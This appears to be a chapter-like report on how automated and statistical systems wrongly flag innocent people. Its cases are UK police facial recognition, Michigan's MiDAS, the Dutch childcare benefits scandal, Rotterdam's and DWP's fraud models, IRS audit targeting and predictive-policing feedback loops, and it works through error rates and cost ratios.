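A second reviewer helps less than it might seem. If each reviewer wrongly accepted one false match in ten and they judged independently, one false match in 100 would get past both. But an investigator usually knows that an operator has already confirmed the match. If that knowledge, or the resemblance itself, led the investigator to accept half of the operator's mistakes, one in 20 would get past both.

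### When officers treat a match as proof

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures showing several faces.

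These findings undermine the Home Office's assurance that investigators always seek other evidence, but they don't give a value for q. A "small number" of bad cases could mean that the check nearly always works, or that records were poor, since forces did not always log their searches. The inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If only one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 29 such arrests a year.

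As of November 2025, forces had told the National Police Chiefs' Council of no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database. This is weak evidence of safety, because a force can report such an arrest only if somebody realises that the suspect is innocent and knows that a face search led to the arrest. The count also excludes people whom police questioned but did not arrest.

The wrongful arrest that POST links to a retrospective search came two months later. The Guardian reported that police arrested the man, a software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest, so human review had failed to catch the error.

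Even extra evidence can mislead, as a Florida case shows. In 2023, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. A face search by the Jacksonville sheriff's office returned what police described as a 93% match with a man who lived about 300 miles away. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photos. Police arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

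The 93% was only a similarity score. The witnesses' choice was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because software had selected this man for his resemblance to the person they had seen. Suppose a witness picks the real offender 60% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. Being picked would then multiply an ordinary suspect's odds of guilt by six, but those of a suspect found through a face search by only 1.2.

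A check is useful only if a lookalike would probably fail it. Phone location data, fingerprints, work records and a link to the victim do not depend on a person's appearance. Asking where the suspect was at the time is a small burden compared with an arrest. Police could require at least one such piece of evidence before arresting anyone based on a face match, which would reduce q without losing any leads at the search stage. This would slow some urgent cases, and for some offenders the face may be all that police have.

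### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office expects new software to solve most of the problem. It chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested this algorithm too. The Home Office's summary of the test (2025) concludes that the software can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between demographic groups, but the summary gives no error rates.

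In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected the algorithm to be in use that year. In November 2026, when it announced plans for a law on police face recognition, it promised that forces could start using the new algorithm "from next year". The old software will therefore have been in use for more than two years after police chiefs learned of its bias.

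The new algorithm will also need a threshold. A finding of "no significant variation" applies only at certain settings. For the NEC software, it applied at 0.60 but not at 0.58. The Home Office intends to base the initial settings on the laboratory's evidence and monitor the results, but it leaves later changes to the police "as a matter of operational policy". If forces found that the new system returned too few leads, they could ask for a lower threshold again.

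## How did benefit-fraud systems come to accuse so many innocent people?

British police should check a face match before acting on it, but from 2013 to 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program treat mismatches in its records as fraud and impose heavy fines without anyone checking. The agency later reviewed those fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. The Dutch tax office, the city of Rotterdam and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used machine-learning models, but the harm from a wrong flag still depended mostly on what officials did next.

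### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024). State auditors found that mistakes and fraud at the agency had cost $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). In October 2013 the agency switched to a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

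MiDAS used fixed rules to compare claimants' records with employers'. It was not a learned model and had no score or threshold. A federal appeals court described the process, as claimants alleged it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the program found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. It then issued a finding of fraud against anyone who did not reply within ten days or whose answers matched its rules for fraud.

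Many of the discrepancies did not exist, because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, her wages would average $500 a week over the 13 weeks. She would then appear to have hidden $500 in each week she was out of work. This averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

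The agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times their value. If the woman in the example had received $300 a week, she would owe $2,100 in benefits and up to $8,400 in penalties. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The audit it covered found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

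According to Government Technology, MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, when the agency stopped making automatic findings. Some of the cases dated back to 2007. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings that involved staff. Of the first 14,454, it upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, though the automatic findings may have covered different kinds of case. Some people whose findings were reversed may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

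In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Bridge Michigan put the number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000 and reported that the agency had also awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### Dutch parents who had to repay everything

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits led politicians to demand a crackdown. Over the following years, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

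The Dutch tax office used a risk classification model that scored benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The model learned from past applications, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax office stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018 and had deleted its records of dual nationality by mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The privacy regulator fined the tax office for its use of nationality data (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). These findings establish discrimination in how applications were selected, but BTW Media cautions against treating them as a finding about every family's file.

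Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. A parliamentary inquiry learned in 2020 that they had assumed about 80% of the parents in such groups were at fault and 20% were innocent. In one case in 2014, they stopped the benefits of 230 families overnight. If the assumption had been right, 46 families would have been innocent. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that officials later admitted they had found fraud in only 27 cases, which leaves 203 families wrongly accused. The investigation's precision was therefore about 12%, but people led it, so this figure does not measure the model's precision.

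The worst harm came from how the tax office calculated debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove it. If a mother received €12,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share, she might have to repay the full €12,000. Officials often asked for documents without explaining what was missing. They also refused an ordinary payment plan to parents who they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence.

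The country's highest administrative court, the Raad van State, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Aleid Wolfsen, head of the privacy regulator, called the court's rulings against the parents "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

The model was designed to detect inaccurate applications, so flagging the mother with the missing €300 would have been correct. Even a model that never flagged an accurate application would have sent people like her into a process that turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Better predictions therefore could not have prevented this harm, and counting false positives understates it because the count leaves out people whose applications did contain mistakes.

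People could also remain under suspicion for years. The Dutch tax office kept a separate blacklist of about a quarter of a million people. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and there was no way to get off it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised compensation. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that a later inquiry found the government had acted illegally, MPs and the press had hyped up fraud, and the same thing could happen again. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

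### When the claimant has to prove innocence

Michigan treated a claimant's failure to reply as evidence of fraud, and the Dutch tax office treated a missing receipt as grounds for taking back a year's benefit. Both put the burden of proof on the person accused. This can matter a lot even when the system flags the same people. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system flags 1,000 claimants, of whom 200 are guilty and 800 are innocent.

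Suppose that when the agency has to prove its case, it finds enough evidence against 75% of the guilty and, by mistake, 1% of the innocent. Suppose also that when claimants have to clear themselves, 60% of the guilty and the innocent alike never reply and so lose automatically. Among those who reply, the agency would still catch 75% of the guilty and would clear all the innocent.

| Who has to prove the case | Guilty people sanctioned | Innocent people sanctioned | Precision of the sanctions |
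|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | 150 | 8 | 95% |
| The claimant | 180 | 480 | 27% |

With the same model and threshold, moving the burden of proof to the claimant catches 30 more guilty people and punishes 472 more innocent ones, or about 16 more innocent people for each additional guilty one. The reply rate matters most for innocent people who have moved house, are ill or don't understand the letter, because the agency learns nothing about them when they don't reply.

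An agency has to require some proof from claimants, since often only they have the payslips or childcare bills. But it doesn't have to treat a missed deadline as proof of fraud, and it can keep paying while it waits for the documents, as HMRC now does for a month in its Child Benefit checks.

### Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a Dutch group of investigative journalists, found that the model scored each person from 0 to 1 using 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective opinions. The model had learned from 12,707 past investigations, according to a *Wired* article republished by PS News (2023).

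The city ranked recipients by score and referred the top 10%, around 3,000 people, for investigation, without setting a minimum probability of fraud. A quota like this flags the same number of people however much fraud there is that year.

Some flagged people only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the end of all payments, according to Lighthouse Reports.

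Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city then gave the model and its training data to reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired*. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the reporters found that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. They tested which kinds of people got high scores, not how many of the people investigated had done nothing wrong.

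van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 because of the journalists' report. The report may have ended any prospect of bringing it back, but the auditors had already brought about the pause two years earlier.

### Britain's checks on Universal Credit

New Universal Credit claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. After DWP let people apply online, it received about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. It responded with several controls, including a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent.

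Staff review each request the model flags and decide whether to pay. They do not see the score or know that the model flagged the request, and DWP mixes in some low-risk requests so that staff can't assume everyone is under suspicion. If they approve a flagged request, the money typically arrives one day later than it otherwise would, according to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). This delay is far less serious than a Michigan fraud finding. A mistaken refusal harms an honest claimant more than the delay does, though she can apply again.

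DWP has not published the threshold. Its entry in the government's algorithm register, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, leaves out how often the department uses the tool and most details of the tool's data. The department says publishing this information could help fraudsters.

The fairness assessment also does not give the model's precision, but the available figures allow a rough upper limit. DWP found that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. It estimates that fraud and error account for £0 to £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances, or at most 7.5%. If the same range applies to the share of requests, at most about 22% of flagged requests are fraudulent and at least about 78% are legitimate.

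That estimate depends on the sample reflecting all requests. DWP says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample had been high-risk, the fraud rate among flagged requests could have been at most twice the sample's rate, so DWP presumably weighted the results or took the same fraction of each group. DWP also counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the request, so wrongful refusals make the model look better.

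The savings have been small. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior civil servant, put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. At a precision of 22%, the model would flag some 8,400 legitimate requests a year, and the savings would cover costs and harm of up to about £200 for each. If only 2.5% of all requests were fraudulent, there would be about 30,000 legitimate flags a year and the figure would be £56. A one-day delay probably does less harm than that to most people, though perhaps not to someone with no money for food. DWP would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool when asked by reporters, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

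The model is less precise for older claimants. It flagged 55-to-65-year-olds 2.8 times as often as 35-to-44-year-olds, but those flags were only 58% as likely to be correct. DWP therefore checks older people on weaker evidence. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) concludes that the model refers too many older claimants and too many foreign nationals.

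The case is weaker for foreign nationals. The model flagged them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but staff refused almost the same share of flagged requests from each group. By the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, the model treats the two groups alike. But that measure is reassuring only if staff judge both groups by the same standard. The IMA, a British body that protects the rights of EU citizens, inspected the model privately and was satisfied that nationality was not one of its inputs (IMA, 2026).

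DWP promised to retrain the model. In July 2026 it sent MPs an assessment of how well the model works, and the MPs published it in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks existing Universal Credit claims. DWP reviewed 1.15 million of them between August 2022 and March 2025. In 2024–25 it found something wrong with 20%, so four in five people reviewed had correct claims. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a claimant with a history of suicidal thoughts whom DWP reviewed repeatedly. Her case shows that a review can be much worse than an inconvenience even without an accusation of fraud, though one account can't establish how common such harm is.

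DWP may soon choose more of these reviews with a machine-learning model. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to help pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. This is consistent with the department's assurance to UK Parliament, which covered only direct referrals for fraud investigation.

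### A cost ratio nobody chose

A system's break-even value of r is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of correct ones. If r is below that value, flagging nobody would do less harm. The table also includes an older DWP risk score for Housing Benefit. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that about two thirds of the claims this score had marked as high-risk over three years were legitimate.

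| System | Wrong flags per correct flag | What a wrong flag led to |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, fully automatic | 13 | Fraud finding, repayment and fine |
| MiDAS, some staff involvement | 0.9 | Fraud finding, repayment and fine |
| Dutch group investigation, 2014 | 7.5 | Payments stopped, benefits reclaimed |
| Universal Credit advances | At least 3.6 (estimate) | Usually a one-day delay |
| Targeted Case Review, 2024–25 | 4 | A review of the claim |
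| Housing Benefit risk score | About 2 | A review of the claim |

A ratio of 4 may be reasonable when a flag leads to a short review. MiDAS's average ratio of 13 is hard to defend, because each wrong flag was a finding of fraud with a fine attached. Blackstone's maxim implies a ratio of 1/10 for punishing someone, so MiDAS in effect gave a missed fraud about 130 times as much weight, relative to a wrongful punishment, as Blackstone gave a missed crime.

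The audits, court rulings and inquiries show no sign that officials ever chose such a ratio, the way Philadelphia's probation department did, or tuned a system to accuse more innocent people. The closest thing to a statement of intent is a remark by the head of Universal Credit, quoted in Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". He may only have meant that any selection has to treat some claims as riskier than others. DWP must have picked a cut-off for its advances model, but it has not made its reasons public.

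The agencies chose to count the money their anti-fraud work saved or brought in. DWP mainly judges this work by the estimated savings in benefit spending, and it has raised its target for Targeted Case Review from £2 billion to £13.6 billion. Dutch officials had to show that their anti-fraud work paid for itself. In Michigan, the penalties went into a fund that reportedly grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. After the 93% error rate became public, Congressman Sander Levin called for a full audit of that fund, according to Michigan Public (2016).

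If an agency counts only money, wrongly flagging someone costs it just the staff time. Investigators are expensive, so this usually limits the number of flags. MiDAS removed that limit by making accusations almost free. The penalties even made false accusations profitable, because an innocent person who paid brought in more money than one the agency left alone. By Elkan's reasoning, an agency with such costs does best by accusing everybody.

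Auditors also pressed Michigan's agency to be stricter. Before MiDAS, they criticized it for missing fraud, and afterwards they criticized it for leniency. A later audit found that it had set penalties too low about half the time and might have missed out on another $840 million, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported.

This explanation fits DWP less well. The department measures how long its advances model delays legitimate payments and checks some low-risk requests at random. An agency indifferent to wrong flags would have little reason to do either. DWP also tracks the share of case reviews that find an error, but this measures only wasted effort. The share would be the same whether a needless review took the claimant ten minutes or made her ill.

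Missing weights don't explain every wrong accusation either. Averaging a worker's wages over weeks when she earned nothing is a mistake however false accusations are weighed against missed fraud, and fixing it would have spared innocent people without letting any fraudster go. Neglect of wrongly accused people better explains why the mistake lasted almost two years. If Michigan's agency had counted false accusations as a harm, it would have had a reason to check some of its findings by hand. Because 93% of them were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have revealed the problem.

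### Would random or human selection have been fairer?

Agencies cannot avoid selecting cases. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, £6.5 billion of it through fraud. Before it introduced the advances model and other controls, every applicant for an advance had to attend an interview, which treated people equally but made them all wait. Dropping controls is also risky. Michigan's agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, and a consultants' report later estimated that the state lost about $8.5 billion to fraud in 19 months.

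Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a check, but it finds less fraud. To catch as many fraudulent advances with random checks, DWP would have to review about 2.9 times as many requests. Even claimants aged 55 to 65 would not benefit from that, because the model flags them at most 2.8 times as often as the average claimant. That limit follows because it flags them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, the age group with the lowest rate. The clear exception is people over 65, who make only 0.1% of the requests but are flagged 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. If DWP made the same number of checks as now but chose them at random, older people would face fewer checks, but the department would catch only about a third as much fraud.

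In 2024–25, 20% of DWP's targeted case reviews found an error, compared with 24% of the Universal Credit claims in its random sample. DWP says the sample counted any mistake of more than 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. That may well explain the gap, but the department still has no published figure showing that its targeting finds more errors per review than picking claims at random. A fair test would apply the same definition of an error to both groups.

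Human selection also has a poor record in these cases. People, not a model, chose the 230 Dutch families and decided whose name went on the blacklist. DWP withdrew almost 200 civil penalties issued between 2023 and 2025 because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence, according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). Human and automated selection are rarely compared on the same claims, although Amsterdam compared them when it piloted its Smart Check model.

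## How does the choice of what to predict change who is wrongly investigated?

Penalties apply only to errors that the labels record, so even a very large penalty for false positives would not apply to the wrongful refusals that DWP counts as correct flags. The labels also depend on what a benefit agency chooses to predict, which could be deliberate fraud, any overpayment, or overpayments above £1,000. Flagging a claimant who made an honest £50 mistake is correct under the second definition but a false positive under the other two.

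The best evidence on this choice comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which audits some taxpayers at random as well as those it suspects. Researchers can use the random audits to work out whom the IRS would have investigated if it had predicted something else.

### Two taxpayers and one audit

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two people. The figures are invented.

| | Taxpayer A | Taxpayer B |
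|---|---|---|
| Chance of having underpaid | 80% | 20% |
| Amount owed if so | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected penalty for not auditing, if every miss counts as 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected penalty for not auditing, if misses count by money | $400 | $4,000 |
| Chance that an audit targets an innocent person | 20% | 80% |

If every miss counts equally, the agency should audit A. If each miss is weighted by the money lost, as in the banks' thresholds for payments of different sizes, it should audit B, who is four times as likely to be innocent. Auditing B can still be the better choice even after counting the harm of a wrong audit. If that harm is $1,000, the expected net benefit is $400 − $200 = $200 for auditing A and $4,000 − $800 = $3,200 for auditing B.

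Audit costs can reverse the choice again. Suppose a letter to A costs $23 and an examination of B's business accounts costs $370, which are close to the averages that *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports for two kinds of audit. For the price of auditing B, the agency could audit 16 people like A, about three of them innocent, and expect to find $6,400 instead of the $4,000 expected from B.

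### Whether someone underpaid, or by how much

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues compared these targets using almost 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained some models to predict whether a person had underpaid by more than $200, and others to predict the amount underpaid. Each model then picked 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million people a year, to match the average audit rate at the time. The table counts an audit as wrong if the person had not underpaid by more than $200.

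| Model | Target | Underpaid tax found per year | Wrong audits | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Whether | $6.07 billion | 12.8% (144,000) | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% (39,000) | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% (262,000) | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicted whether people had underpaid was rarely wrong, but it found only half as much money as the simple model, which resembles the method the IRS has historically used. It selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth. Yet the random audits showed that underpayment becomes more common as income rises, and that the largest unpaid sums are at the top. Black and colleagues suggest that underpayment is harder to predict for individual high earners, so a model that selects near-certain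 cases leaves them out. When the model instead predicted the amount underpaid, the audit rate rose almost steadily with income.

Changing what the random forest predicted brought in $6.75 billion more a year after the agency's costs, but it also led to audits of about 223,000 additional compliant people. That is roughly $30,000 for each extra wrong audit, which seems a good trade unless audits are extremely harmful. But the study did not measure the burden on taxpayers, and recovered tax is partly a transfer of money rather than a gain to society.

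The advantage also depends on the agency having enough money, because auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million and chose the audits with the highest predicted return per dollar, almost all the people selected had lower incomes, whatever the model was trained to predict. Between 29% and 35% of those audits were wrong.

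### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They applied these estimates to 148 million tax returns for 2014, about 780,000 of which the IRS had audited.

The researchers then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in two ways. The first counted a person with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which tends to understate the gap. The second fitted a straight line relating that probability to the audit rate, which tends to overstate it. Voter records from North Carolina, which list race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits. Within those limits, the IRS audited Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often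 as others. On the lower estimate, the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Software chose most of these audits without using race. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underpayment, so larger underpayments by Black claimants did not explain the gap. The audit rate was higher even for Black claimants who had not underpaid at all, which means they also had a higher false positive rate.

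Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants to audit. They trained one model to predict wrongly claimed credits and another to predict total underpaid tax from any source. They also calculated whom the agency would have audited if it had known the true amounts. The audit rates below use the lower estimate of the gap.

| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
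|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | n/a |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target reversed the gap but barely affected how often the models were wrong. When the models predicted wrongly claimed credits, 10.9% of the selected audits found no underpayment, compared with 9.8% when they predicted total underpaid tax.

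The two targets pick up different mistakes. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, for example because the child lived elsewhere for more than half the year. About 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others made this kind of error. Differences in family structure may explain part of the gap, since an unmarried partner who helps support a child often can't claim the credit for that child. The largest total underpayments come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and few of these owners are Black.

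Public documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for wrongly claimed credits, and the model with that target produced nearly the same gap as the IRS. The target explains only part of the actual gap of 2.0 percentage points, because perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits would have left a gap of 1.1. Some of the rest probably came from poor data. The birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked the father's details, which made it harder to confirm that a father was entitled to claim.

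Predicting total underpaid tax would have raised the share of audits involving a substantial business from 3% to 93%. At the average costs above, each audit would have cost about $310 more and found about $4,200 more in underpaid tax. The agency could therefore have gained from the change, though it might have had to audit fewer people at first.

### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings. The IRS introduced a new scoring model for returns processed from 2024 and filled in some of the missing details about parents. The division that handles most EITC audits started 53% fewer of them in the 2024 financial year, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the agency's official watchdog.

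Cutting the number of audits reduces wrong audits but doesn't necessarily make the selection fairer. If a 53% cut applied equally to both groups' 2014 audit rates, 1.4% of Black claimants and 0.5% of others would still be audited, a ratio of nearly three to one.

The IRS also planned two trials of machine-learning models, one to detect all kinds of credit errors and the other to detect false business expenses. The second trial began in August 2024. TIGTA found in May 2025 that the agency had no results yet and had set no goals for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

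Staff cuts then disrupted enforcement. The IRS lost about 27% of its audit and collection staff in the 2025 financial year, and audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). The division responsible for small businesses and self-employed people started no new audits from March to September 2025, although a focus on total underpaid tax would require auditing these groups.

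The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals that year, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so the cuts did not fall mainly on audits of the rich. Audits still concentrate on the richest and poorest taxpayers (Hood 2026, *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*). The agency has blamed a lack of resources for its reliance on cheap postal audits of EITC claimants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. A smaller workforce gives it more reason to rely on them. In October 2026 the head of the IRS was promoting an "AI-first" agency to get more out of its staff (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). More AI won't reduce the gap if the models are still built to find the same thing, and the 2026 figures on staffing and audits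 do not show whether it has narrowed.

### The people nobody investigated

Most agencies have no random audits, so they find out whether someone is guilty only if they investigate that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Rotterdam's welfare model, for example, was trained on past investigations.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 taxpayers each include 100 who have underpaid. The agency audits 200 people at random from the first group and 20 from the second, and catches 20 underpayers in the first and 2 in the second. If it records everyone else as honest, the first group appears to have ten times as many offenders as the second. A model trained on those records would learn to flag people in the first group.

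A larger penalty for misses would not help. With a weight of 10, training would penalize the model heavily for missing any of the 22 offenders who were caught, but it would also penalize the model for flagging any of the 178 undetected offenders, because it would treat them as innocent.

Training only on people the agency has audited avoids that mistake, but it can introduce another. If the agency audited people in the second group only after a tip-off, perhaps half of those audited would turn out to be guilty. Unless the records mentioned the tip-offs, the model would rate the second group as riskier.

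Investigations can also label honest people as guilty. If a taxpayer doesn't answer a postal audit, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of postal EITC audits went against the taxpayer because the letter wasn't delivered or the taxpayer didn't reply or replied inadequately. A model trained on those outcomes would partly predict who has trouble with official letters. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply, and that failing to reply doesn't prove a claim was wrong.

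### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Most police models learn from arrests or recorded crimes, which may partly reflect where police look, a concern also raised in the COMPAS dispute. Suppose 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police catch 40% of offenders in the first and 20% in the second. The arrest rates are then 4% and 2%, so the model treats people in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to offend.

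If police flag anyone with at least a 3% chance of arrest, they flag people in the first neighbourhood once their chance of offending reaches 7.5%, and people in the second once it reaches 15%. The threshold formula implies that they treat a missed offender as about 12 times as bad as a wrong flag in the first neighbourhood, but only about 6 times as bad in the second. Choosing a different r would move both thresholds, but the second would still be twice the first.

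### When patrols create the data

Predictions about places can make the distortion grow, because police find more crime where the program sends them and then add those crimes to its data. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this with PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crimes will happen. They gave its algorithm 2010 records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and estimated actual drug use by combining a national survey with a simulated population of the city.

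Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police records were concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white areas. The program would have sent officers back to those areas, targeting Black residents about twice as often as white residents despite similar estimated drug use. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% more recorded crime wherever the program sent officers, and the gap in predicted risk between those places and the rest of the city widened.

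Some readers objected that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, answered that the Oakland data were crime reports too. Drug crime records are still an extreme case of data that depend on where officers patrol, since drug crimes seldom have a victim who calls the police. Burglary records depend much less on patrols.

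Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour. With s for the share of patrols sent to the first area, and a and b for the chances of discovering a crime on a patrol in each, the expected ratio of new balls is

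(s × a) / ((1 − s) × b)

If a and b are equal, this is s/(1 − s), so the new data repeat the initial imbalance in patrols. If a is even slightly larger than b, the first area's share keeps growing until it gets nearly all the patrols. In a simpler version where police assign each round of patrols based only on the previous round's discoveries, an area with 20% more crime than the other, or 55% of the total, goes from half the patrols to 86% after ten rounds.

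Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some discoveries. A crime found in the first area counts only with probability 1 − s, and one found in the second only with probability s. The ratio of new balls becomes

(s × a × (1 − s)) / ((1 − s) × b × s) = a / b

so the patrols settle at the areas' true shares of discoverable crime. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it entirely.

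In a field trial in Los Angeles, officers received patrol locations from an algorithm on some days and from human crime analysts on others, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested on the two kinds of days. Police made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but not after adjusting for the higher crime rates there.

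Two of the three researchers helped found PredPol, although random assignment gives the result some protection from bias. A more important limitation is that the analysts, like the algorithm, worked from police records. The trial suggests the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, but both may have sent officers to the wrong places. The trial also doesn't rule out a feedback loop that takes years to develop.

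### Checking people at random

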